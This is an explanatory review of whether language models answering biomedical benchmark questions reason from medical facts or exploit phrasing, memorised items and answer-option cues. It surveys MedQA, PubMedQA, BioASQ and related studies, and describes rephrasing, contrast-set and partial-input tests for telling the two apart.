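# Do language models answering biomedical questions reason about the domain or exploit phrasing, and how can one tell?

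## Biomedical question sets and the ways a model can get an answer right

Biomedical question answering is the task of answering questions about medicine and biology, from a licensing-exam case to a researcher's query about a gene. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and they answer a question by continuing it. Researchers grade them on question sets, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. On several well-known sets, the best models now get nearly every question right. The score alone does not show whether a model worked from the facts of the case to the answer or exploited something in the phrasing, the format or the options that gave the answer away.

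### What the question sets ask

Most items consist of question text followed by answer options. The question text is often a short patient case, which examiners call a vignette. The options are one right answer and several wrong ones, called distractors, that a good examiner makes tempting.

MedQA is a collection of exam questions for doctors. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 English questions from the US medical licensing examination and mock versions of it, plus two larger sets from mainland China and Taiwan. Of 100 English questions the team sampled, 98 described a patient and then asked for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test or something similar. One describes a man with painful urination, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, and asks for the cause (chlamydia). Another requires the reader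 first to recognise the nerve disease ALS from a mixture of wasted muscle and abnormal reflexes, and then to pick the gene whose mutation can cause it. To stay within US fair-use law, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options.

MedMCQA has the same four-option format, but most of its items test plain recall, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) note in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The average question is about 13 tokens long (words, roughly), against 117 in MedQA, so there is seldom room to describe a patient. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can reason about a case, even if the model didn't exploit the phrasing.

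MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects, from law to physics. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Medical papers usually report results on six of the subjects, including anatomy, medical genetics and professional medicine. These subjects include both clinical vignettes and recall questions. In one vignette, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model must identify which damaged vessel explains it.

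PubMedQA and BioASQ start from the research literature. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built PubMedQA from articles whose titles are questions, for example whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. In nearly all the items the team examined, the answer depends on interpreting the study's numbers. Some current work withholds the whole abstract. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which presents a system that searches the literature before it answers, uses the 500 test questions this way. A "PubMedQA score" can therefore refer to two rather different tasks.

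Working biomedical experts write the questions for BioASQ, a yearly competition, based on what they needed to know in their own work. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each type: a yes/no question (do CpG islands, a kind of DNA region, coincide with the places where transcription starts?), a factoid question answered with one name (which virus causes infectious mononucleosis?), a list question (which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?) and a question answered with a paragraph. The experts avoid controversial questions and those without a clear answer in the literature, which makes grading possible but also makes the questions more clear-cut than those in actual research.

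| Question set | Source of the questions | Test items | Answer format | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exams and mock tests | 1,273 | Four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 6,150 | Four options | 25% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | Free online practice and course questions | 1,089 | Four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research articles | 500 | Yes, no or maybe | 55%, by always answering yes |
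| BioASQ 2026 | Biomedical experts' own queries | 280 | Yes/no, a name, a list or a paragraph | Varies with the type |

The last column gives the chance level, the score a model would get with no knowledge. For questions with four options, it is 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly among the positions. The number of options is a poor guide when one answer is more common than the others. In PubMedQA, 55.2% of the labelled items have the answer yes, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 55.2% on them, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three possible answers. One human reader, working under the same conditions as the models, scored 78.0%.

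### Current scores

When MedQA appeared in 2020, the best model tested answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.84% on the four-option version and between 91.91% and 100% on the six medical subjects of MMLU. Newer models score only slightly higher on MedQA because there is little left to gain. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 of the 1,273 questions correctly (96.86%), one more than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. As a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues put the 95th-percentile score on the US medical licensing exam at around 87%.

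*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the older medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the top for the sets to separate them. The 61 models tested averaged 78% on MedQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of specialist-level questions.

Results on BioASQ are more uneven. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from four rounds in which experts had supplied the relevant passages. The best systems in each round answered every yes/no question correctly, 65 in total. On factoid questions, the best scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, on a scale that gives full credit when the right name is first in the system's list, half when it is second, and so on. The gap may narrow once experts add acceptable synonyms to the answer key. But producing a name is also harder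 than choosing between yes and no, and the model has no answer options to help it.

### Four routes to the same letter

Here is an invented item of the MedQA kind, with a flaw left in on purpose.

> A 58-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Three weeks ago his doctor added a second drug. He now feels weak, and his blood potassium is 6.3 mmol/L (normal: 3.5 to 5.0). Which drug did the doctor most likely add?
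>
> (A) Amlodipine
> (B) Hydrochlorothiazide
> (C) Spironolactone, 25 mg once daily in the morning
> (D) Doxazosin

A model can infer the correct answer, C, from the findings. Potassium is high, so the new drug probably makes the body retain it. Lisinopril already lowers aldosterone, the hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium, and spironolactone blocks the aldosterone that remains. Hydrochlorothiazide increases potassium excretion, while amlodipine and doxazosin mainly relax blood vessels. This inference is domain reasoning, which means applying biomedical facts and relations to the details of the case.

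A model could also answer correctly from a single remembered fact. If it associates spironolactone with high potassium, it can ignore the rest of the vignette, including the lisinopril and the timing. The association is real medical knowledge, and recall of such facts is what most MedMCQA items are meant to test. A case item, however, is meant to test reasoning from the patient's details, which the model can skip if it relies on the association alone.

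The model may also have seen the question during training. If this question and its key were on a website in the training data, the model could reproduce "C" from memory. Researchers call the presence of test items or close copies in the training data contamination, and the medical sets are badly exposed to it. The MedQA and MMLU questions were free to read online before anyone assembled them. Florea and colleagues warn that contamination can turn an apparent reasoning task into recollection. Because exams repeat questions, Pal and colleagues kept the mock tests for training and the real exams for testing, and they dropped test questions whose wording was more than 90% similar to another question in the set. This protects against overlap inside MedMCQA, but a reworded duplicate would pass the filter, and a model could still have been trained on the same exam from elsewhere on the web.

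The fourth route uses the item's flaw, which is that option C is the longest and the only one with a dose. An examiner who takes more care over the right answer than over the distractors produces this sort of difference, and a model trained on thousands of exam questions could learn to use it without learning what spironolactone is. The extra length is a surface cue, a feature of wording, format or options that predicts the right answer without the inference that the item is meant to test. A model takes a shortcut only if it uses the cue to reach its answer, and an item can contain a cue that the model does not use. Griot and colleagues recall a well-known case from image recognition, in which a system identified melanoma by the ruler in the photograph.

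Cues can also come from how a question set was built. PubMedQA has a supplement of 211,300 training items that a program made from article titles. The program turned each title from a statement into a question by moving or adding a verb ("X predicts Y" became "Does X predict Y?") and set the label by whether the statement contained a negation. The resulting questions follow templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names. In the supplement, 92.8% of the answers are yes, so a model trained on it could do very well by learning to answer yes to questions that fit these templates, whatever the abstract reports.

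Jin and colleagues tried a rule on MedQA that needs no training or understanding of the text. It counts how often words from the question and words from each option appear within ten words of each other in medical textbooks, and picks the option with the strongest association. The rule scored 31.1% on the English questions, six points above chance. A search engine that looked for textbook sentences matching the question and option scored 36.1%, nearly as high as the best neural network at the time. So in 2020 simple word matching could account for almost all of the models' performance. It cannot account for a score of 97%, though subtler cues might still account for part of that score.

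All four routes earn the same mark. Freyer and colleagues told the general-purpose models to return a single letter and compared it with the key. Florea and colleagues had GPT-5 write out its reasoning first and saved the text, but they too computed accuracy from the final letter. The one explanation that the total does exclude is luck. Suppose that a model has the answer to a share *k* of the items, by whatever route, and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score is then

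*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

For GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.86%, this gives *k* ≈ 0.958. The model has some better-than-chance way of reaching the answer on about 96 of every 100 items, and any split of those 96 among the four routes would produce the same score.

Freyer and colleagues did not measure how much of MedQA was in their models' training data, but they flagged 108 items that may refer to a picture missing from the text. Excluding these items raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 96.86% to 96.91%, which implies that it answered about 104 of the 108 correctly. Nobody checked how many of the items need their picture, and the text may often be enough. Where it is not, the model reached any correct answer by a different route from the one the examiner intended.

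### Why the route matters

A shortcut works only as long as the cue is there. If the potassium in the invented case changes from 6.3 to 2.9, the best answer becomes hydrochlorothiazide. A model that reasons from the findings will switch to it, while one that picks the longest option or has memorized the letter will stay with spironolactone. Changes with no medical content can also affect results. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options does so for some models, particularly smaller ones and xAI's Grok 4.

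Unlike patients and researchers, an examiner supplies the facts needed for the answer and guarantees that one of four options is right. The man in the invented case would more likely write that he has felt weak since starting a new tablet, without giving a potassium value or a list of drugs, and the right response might be to arrange a blood test. Freyer and colleagues similarly say that the questions in their own benchmark are based on the assumption that the information supplied is enough to choose an answer, whereas a patient's record may not be enough.

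## Three views of what high scores show

Researchers mostly agree on the scores but disagree about what produces them. Some argue that models largely exploit patterns in medical text, and others that models largely apply biomedical knowledge. A third group thinks researchers cannot distinguish the two using the existing question sets. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what should count as knowledge.

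### Models largely exploit patterns of text

The case for this view begins with how models learn. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a passage. Its error on each token is

−log *p*,

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to make this error smaller. Suppose that the passage is an exam question followed by its key. The model can raise the probability of the right letter by working out the physiology, by storing the question or by using a cue such as option length. Each of these lowers the error, and nothing in the formula favours the physiology. Wording is often easier to learn than medicine, so holders of this view expect models to learn a good deal of wording.

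Examiners also write to a formula. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reprints a MedQA item about a 35-year-old woman who has had double vision for a month and has trouble climbing stairs. Her symptoms get worse after exercise and disappear with a few hours' rest, and her eyelid droops when she looks at the ceiling for two minutes. The answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system blocks signals from nerves to muscles. An examiner needs one defensible answer, so the vignette has the classic signs and hardly anything else. Textbooks introduce the disease in nearly these terms, as weakness that worsens with use and improves with rest. A model trained on many textbooks could name the disease without using any knowledge about nerves.

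Many test questions have also been online for years with their answer keys. Stanford researchers who replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" interpret high scores largely this way, as does *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research paper.

The argument from training is incomplete, because predicting medical text well may require learning medical relations. A model will better predict the last paragraph of an unfamiliar case report if it can work out what was wrong with the patient. Training has also changed. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of reasoning in medical language models, distinguishes ordinary models from newer ones trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. This training gives a model practice at inference, but if the developer rewards only the final answer, a model that uses a cue to pick the right option is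 still rewarded.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, presented 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At one stage the models had to give the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain what the doctor knows so far. At later stages they had to give tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model was more than 90% accurate on the final diagnosis.

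Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, while models settle too early on one. They add that benchmarks that reward only the final answer encourage this shortcut. Pattern matching would produce roughly the same result, because only a complete vignette resembles many passages that end in the name of one disease.

A model could have an 80% failure rate while judging most of the conditions correctly, because it failed a question unless it included every right option and left out every wrong one. If a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and fails the other 80% of such questions. In the team's statistical analysis of accuracy, models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis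 than on final diagnosis, and their overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%.

Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, and they didn't give the questions to physicians. The study shows that models are weaker at one stage of diagnosis than another. Models that rely on shortcuts could produce this result, but so could models that reason adequately from complete findings and are bad at compiling lists.

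### Models largely apply biomedical knowledge

Holders of this view argue that models relying mainly on remembered items should score much lower on new questions, and that models relying on cues in the answer options should struggle when there are no options. Two studies from late 2026 report high scores in these situations.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a set of 300 new questions. Six models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, wrote difficult five-option questions in the style of specialist board exams. The same six models then judged every question. A question entered the set only if at least four judges found it logically sound and at least four rated its medical accuracy at least 3 out of 5. Each model kept writing until 50 of its questions had passed.

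The team compared these questions with 206,578 public items and documents, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. They looked for exact matches and shared runs of ten tokens, and found no copies or near-copies. All six models then took the whole test, on which blind guessing would give 20%. Their scores ranged from 85.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

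Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of the questions and scored 85.6%. The six models' pooled answer, counted as right if at least three models were right, scored 94.4%. The difference is not statistically significant (P = .08), and a test of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 or 15 points or more.

Pooling answers also helps people, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On 30 of the questions, only one physician answered, and accuracy was 73.3%. On the other 60, two physicians answered and a third settled disagreements. Accuracy there was 91.7%, which makes the models' 94.4% look much less impressive. However, single models averaged 88.2% on the full set, well above the 73.3% for single physicians, although 30 questions are too few to conclude much. The physicians also came from internal medicine, neurology and surgery, while the questions covered 31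 topics.

The main weakness of MedEvalArena is that models wrote the questions. A model asked for a board question may well recombine cases it has read, and a check for shared wording will miss an old case in new words. Models may also write options containing the same giveaways they use when answering. Prem and colleagues found no evidence that models did better on their own questions (P = .22), which counts against giveaways that only the model that wrote the question recognizes, but all six models could produce and recognize the same ones.

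The judging may also have made the test easier. Four of the six models were significantly more likely to give the top accuracy rating to questions they answered correctly. On the 79 questions that got the top rating from all six judges, the models averaged 98.3%. The answer keys do seem sound, since the physicians flagged 17 of their 90 questions as possibly wrong or illogical and another physician upheld the key each time. MedEvalArena is good evidence that models don't need to have seen a question word for word to answer it correctly, but weaker evidence against other shortcuts.

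In its first version, Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises without answer options. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding only on request. If the published case lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would reveal that the request was off track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a rubric that physicians wrote.

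Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests to tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading candidate. The other two watch costs and check for consistency. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

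Most of this ability seems to come from the language model rather than the panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the standard panel. Memory of the published cases is also unlikely to explain the results. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older ones.

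In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered what poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. The decisive fact was not in the text until the panel asked for it, so the correct diagnosis is hard to explain as a response to phrasing. However, o3's failure when working alone is the premature commitment that Rao and colleagues describe.

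The exercise has its own cues, because the journal picks cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and none of the 304 patients turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless. A system that always looks for a serious explanation would therefore do better here than in a clinic. The emergency cases in the *Science* version partly answer this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients.

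The Microsoft results and those of Rao and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Microsoft graded only the final diagnosis, so a system could start with a poor list of possible diagnoses and recover by asking questions. Rao and colleagues graded the list itself and had switched off the reasoning settings.

Another study suggests that models can also do well with limited information. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first posted it in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and a later version appeared in spring 2026. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) adds that earlier models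 struggled with differential diagnosis and that the new results show how much models have improved at it. The model worked from text alone, without the sights and sounds available to a doctor in the room.

Early support for this view came from much weaker models. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to think step by step about US medical licensing exam questions. A medical expert read 50 of its answers and marked what was right and wrong in each.

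| The written reasoning contained at least one | 16 right answers | 34 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |

Answers were more often right when the reasoning was sound, as one would expect if the reasoning produced the answers. But InstructGPT scored almost the same on the licensing questions with step-by-step prompts (46.1% on average) as when it answered directly (46.0%), so it may have been able to reach many of the same answers without the steps it wrote down. With a single reader and 50 texts, the study shows that even an early model could produce correct medical arguments, but not how often its answers depended on them.

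### The question sets cannot tell

Sim and Chen distinguish a reasoning outcome, the conclusion, from reasoning behaviour, the logic that leads to it. Most work on medical models measures the outcome. Someone can therefore accept every score reported so far and still hold that the scores provide little evidence about the behaviour.

In the theory of testing, this is a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as clinical reasoning, and a test has construct validity if its scores really measure that quality. Ahmed Alaa and colleagues and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues both pressed this argument against medical benchmarks in 2025. (Alaa is also one of the researchers behind MedEvalArena.)

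A high score on a licensing exam is a reasonable sign of wider competence in human candidates because of what we assume about them. They have read a limited number of practice questions and spent years with patients and teachers who would have noticed a student with no grasp of medicine. A model may have read nearly every practice question in existence and has had no such supervision, so its score needs separate evidence to support the same conclusion. Such evidence could be that models with higher exam scores also do better on other kinds of clinical tasks.

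MedEvalArena provides a small example of the problem. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same when answering questions, at 88.3% and 88.7%, but language-model judges accepted only 46.0% of the questions DeepSeek wrote, compared with 94.8% of GPT-5.1's. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing questions may test medical reasoning better than answering them, because a sound question requires a consistent case with exactly one best answer. The difference in acceptance rates is only as reliable as the judges' decisions.

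*Counting Clues* tests how well a program can answer exam questions with hardly any reasoning. Jia and colleagues selected 719 five-option MedQA questions in which the test-taker must choose the most likely diagnosis.

Their program first has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the vignette and list five short clinical concepts, marking any that the patient does not have. For the woman with double vision, the list also includes muscle weakness, difficulty climbing stairs, a drooping eyelid and diminished motor strength. The instructions to GPT-4o don't mention diagnosis, so that it won't select findings that favour a particular disease.

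A search tool then counts words in a very large collection of text. *C*(*d*) is the number of times the name of disease *d* appears, and *C*(*d*, *x*) is the number of times it appears within 1,000 tokens of concept *x*. The program uses *C*(*d*, *x*)/*C*(*d*) to estimate the probability that a patient with the disease has finding *x*, and *C*(*d*)/*N* to estimate how common the disease is, where *N* is the number of tokens in the collection.

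The last stage combines these estimates with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a disease given the findings is proportional to how common the disease is, multiplied by the probability of the findings in people who have it. The program assumes that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. This is rarely true, and it is why statisticians call the method naive Bayes. For *k* findings, the product is

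*C*(*d*)/*N* × [*C*(*d*, *x*₁)/*C*(*d*)] × … × [*C*(*d*, *x*ₖ)/*C*(*d*)].

*N* is the same for every option, so the program can ignore it. It adds 0.001 to each count, because a count of zero has no logarithm, and takes logarithms to get a score for each option:

*S*(*d*) = Σ log(*C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) + 0.001) − (*k* − 1) log(*C*(*d*) + 0.001).

The option with the highest score is the answer. One of the wrong options for the woman with double vision is polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles. It appears 58,044 times in one of the text collections. It is near "muscle weakness" 13,024 times, "double vision" 225 times, "difficulty climbing stairs" 103 times, "drooping eyelid" 3 times and "diminished motor strength" never. Its score is therefore

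9.5 + 5.4 + 4.6 + 1.1 − 6.9 − (4 × 10.97) ≈ −30.2.

Myasthenia gravis scores −25.7, the highest of the five. The scores are logarithms, so its lead of 4.5 over polymyositis means the program rates it nearly 90 times as likely. The nerve disease ALS appears near "muscle weakness" more often than polymyositis does, but ALS appears so often in the collection overall (337,568 times) that its score is only −34.9.

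Jia and colleagues compared the program with two language models. For each model, they counted words in its training text or a close reconstruction of it. They also tried a combination that keeps the language model's answer if it is among the program's top three and otherwise uses the program's first choice.

| Text collection | Counting program | Language model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | OLMo Instruct 7B: 44.1% | 47.3% |
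| RedPajama | 44.5% | LLaMA 65B: 47.0% | 50.8% |

Blind guessing would score 20%. So counting which words occur near each other is enough to match these two models.

Similar scores don't show that the language models were counting. The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected by chance from two unrelated methods with those accuracies. They got largely different questions right, which suggests that OLMo was doing something other than counting, though the comparison doesn't show what.

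The program also relies on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than OLMo or LLaMA, the two it is compared with, to identify which findings matter. When a less capable model was used for this step, the program's score on Dolma fell from 46.7% to 44.0%. A bigger limitation is that OLMo and LLaMA are far behind current systems. The program, like the textbook word-matching rule from 2020, scores far below current systems on MedQA. A better version might get closer, since this one treats "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated concepts, but nobody has shown how close.

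### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is about whether association counts as knowledge. Myasthenia gravis appears near "drooping eyelid" in medical writing because drooping eyelids are a symptom of the disease. Jia and colleagues describe their program as a return to an older style of medical software. DXplain, a diagnostic system from the 1980s, links findings to diseases through a network of probabilities that experts designed, and few people would say it exploits phrasing.

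Expert clinicians recognise patterns too. A doctor who sees a band of blisters on one side of the chest thinks of shingles at once, without deriving it from the biology of the virus. If such recognition didn't count as reasoning about the domain, much of good medical practice wouldn't count either. The dispute is better judged by what triggers the answer. The doctor responds to the blisters, a fact about the patient, while a model could be responding to an examiner's stock phrase or the length of an option. A doctor can also usually slow down and reconsider when something doesn't fit, such as blisters that cross to the other side of the body.

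The views also differ on what makes a question new. Someone who worries mainly about memorized items would count 300 questions with no close match in the public sets as new, while someone who worries about patterns of writing would not count questions written by models that learned from thousands of exams, whatever their exact wording. The Microsoft cases are closer to new because many of them appeared after the models' training and have no answer options, but they come from a single journal series with its own conventions.

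Researchers also disagree about which performance to judge. Rao and colleagues tested models in their default state because they were asking whether off-the-shelf systems are safe for patients to rely on. Microsoft built a system to get the most out of a model. Both findings could well be right about the same model, since it might apply medical knowledge when a panel of simulated colleagues forces it to consider alternatives, and otherwise fall back on the most familiar answer.

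The views make different predictions about altered questions. Suppose an examiner keeps the familiar wording of the myasthenia case but changes one finding, so that the woman's strength improves with exercise, as it does in Lambert-Eaton syndrome, a rarer disease of the same nerve-muscle junction. A model that responds mainly to the overall look of the vignette should still answer myasthenia gravis, while one that works from the findings should not.

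## How a test can separate reasoning from the use of surface cues

The two basic ways to test a model are to change a finding, as in the altered myasthenia case, and to change the wording while keeping the findings the same.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance means the answer stays the same when only the wording changes, and sensitivity means it changes to the new correct answer when a decisive fact changes.

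Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both ideas from software engineering to test programs that process language. One was a commercial program that rates tweets as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another should not change the rating, but it did in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should never make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs an answer key, because the tester only compares the output before and after the edit.

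A program can be invariant to rewording without reasoning; one that always answers A is an example. Similarly, a program that answers "myasthenia gravis" whenever a case mentions double vision and a drooping eyelid will give the same answer if an editor reorders the sentences and changes "woman" to "female patient". It will also give that answer if the editor adds that exercise makes the patient stronger, which is evidence against myasthenia gravis.

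Testing only whether a model's answer changes with the facts can also mislead. A model that picks a different option whenever the text departs from a familiar form will change its answer when the potassium in the lisinopril case drops from 6.3 to 2.9, and a tester who counts every change as a success will give it full marks. Requiring the new correct answer helps, but on a four-option item, a model that switches at random to one of the other three options will still be right a third of the time. Rewording the case without changing the potassium would expose such a model, because its answer would change when it should not.

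*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes that the people who build a question set also edit its test items by hand. Each edit should be small enough to leave the surface cues in place but still change the right answer. A model that relies on the cues will keep its old answer. The editors work without consulting a model so that the edits don't target one model's peculiarities.

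Making a model better at ignoring changes that don't affect the answer can make it worse at detecting changes that do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied programs that recognise handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, one program was mathematically guaranteed to give the digit originally shown, however someone altered the pixels within a set limit. The team altered images by hand, within that limit, until people saw a different digit. The program's answer matched theirs on only 12% of these images, no better than chance. A medical model could develop a similar problem if its developer trained it on many rewordings of each question, always with the same answer, and it learned to ignore small differences in general.

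Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a distance measure that always places same-answer changes closer than different-answer changes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For medical questions, this suggests that no mechanical rule, such as "change fewer than five words", can guarantee that an edit preserves the right answer. Inserting "not", for example, changes only one word but can change the answer, so someone who can answer the question has to check the edited version.

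### What each view predicts

The tests differ in which part of the item they alter. A partial-input test withholds part of the item, for example by showing only the answer options. Controlled rephrasing changes the wording but not the clinical facts or the right answer. A held-out template is a sentence pattern that the developer uses for testing but not for training. A none-of-the-others substitution replaces the right option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice.

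| Test | If models largely exploit patterns of text | If models largely apply biomedical knowledge | If the question sets cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the options without the question | Scores well above chance | Scores near chance, unless the options themselves carry medical information | Above-chance scores, which reveal cues in the items but not whether models use them on whole items |
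| Controlled rephrasing | Many changed answers, mostly from right to wrong | Few changes beyond those that rerunning produces | Models with equal ordinary scores lose very different amounts |
| Held-out templates | A large drop | Little or no drop | Scores on familiar templates are a poor guide to scores on new ones |
| Altering single words | Answers follow stock phrases and persist when a decisive finding changes | Answers follow the decisive findings | Models with equal ordinary scores respond to different words |
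| None-of-the-others substitution | A large drop, as models pick a familiar distractor | A small drop, as models can rule out each distractor | A drop that mixes shortcuts with the difficulty of an unusual format |
| Examining written reasoning and internals | The explanation leaves out the cue that produced the answer | Altering a medical step alters the answer | Sensible explanations accompany both shortcuts and reasoning |

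The expected effect of rephrasing a question depends on which pattern the model exploits. A model that has memorized whole questions should do worse, but one that matches keywords should not, because a careful editor will leave most medical terms unchanged. Stable answers after rephrasing are therefore evidence against memorized wording but provide little evidence about keyword matching.

If a model's score on the ordinary questions closely predicted its results on all the altered versions, a researcher could infer its reasoning ability from that score. This would weaken the view that the ordinary question sets cannot distinguish reasoning from the use of surface cues.

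### Other reasons for a changed answer

The simplest problem is an edit that makes the question incoherent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a program added a patient's race and sex to the start of MedQA questions. It usually inserted the age 45 if it did not find an age in the expected position. One case about a young woman with double vision therefore began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer from A to B. Since the text no longer described one coherent patient, the change is very weak evidence about the effect of race or sex. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the exercise as a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

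Less obvious edits can change the meaning too. Adding "I think" or "maybe" to a patient's account makes the patient sound less reliable, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. One remedy is to have physicians judge both versions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sense and Sensitivity* for decisions such as whether a patient needs to be seen in person, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. On the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o still fell by 3.6 percentage points, and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by 13.0.

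The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but this stability is partly a result of the selection, which removed cases where the physicians' majority decision changed. The analysis is better evidence that the edits did not change the correct decision than that physicians are more consistent than models. However, Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions of a case can lead to the same yes-or-no decision without being clinically equivalent.

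An edit can also make a question harder. A model that gets the altered myasthenia case wrong may have noticed the effect of exercise without knowing that it points to the rarer Lambert-Eaton syndrome. A tester can check this by asking the model about the disease directly. The tester can also look at which wrong answer the model gives. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of cases in which the decisive evidence changes. They count a model as trapped only if it diagnoses the original case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one, so a wrong answer that names a third disease does not count.

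A model that memorized a question during training has an advantage on the original wording that it lacks on any reworded version. Its accuracy can therefore drop after rewording even if it reasons well about new cases, and the drop is then a sign of contamination rather than a general dependence on phrasing. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing two rewordings with each other, or by using questions written after the model's training ended.

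A tester can also mistake the use of medical knowledge for the use of a surface cue. If deleting "drooping eyelid" changes the answer, the model has responded to a symptom, as it should. Even without seeing the question, someone who knows that one of the four diseases offered as answers is far more common than the rest has a sensible reason to guess it. A patient's sex or age can also be medically relevant. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to such a factor, not whether it should be. Testers therefore need to decide in advance, with clinical advice, which details ought to matter.

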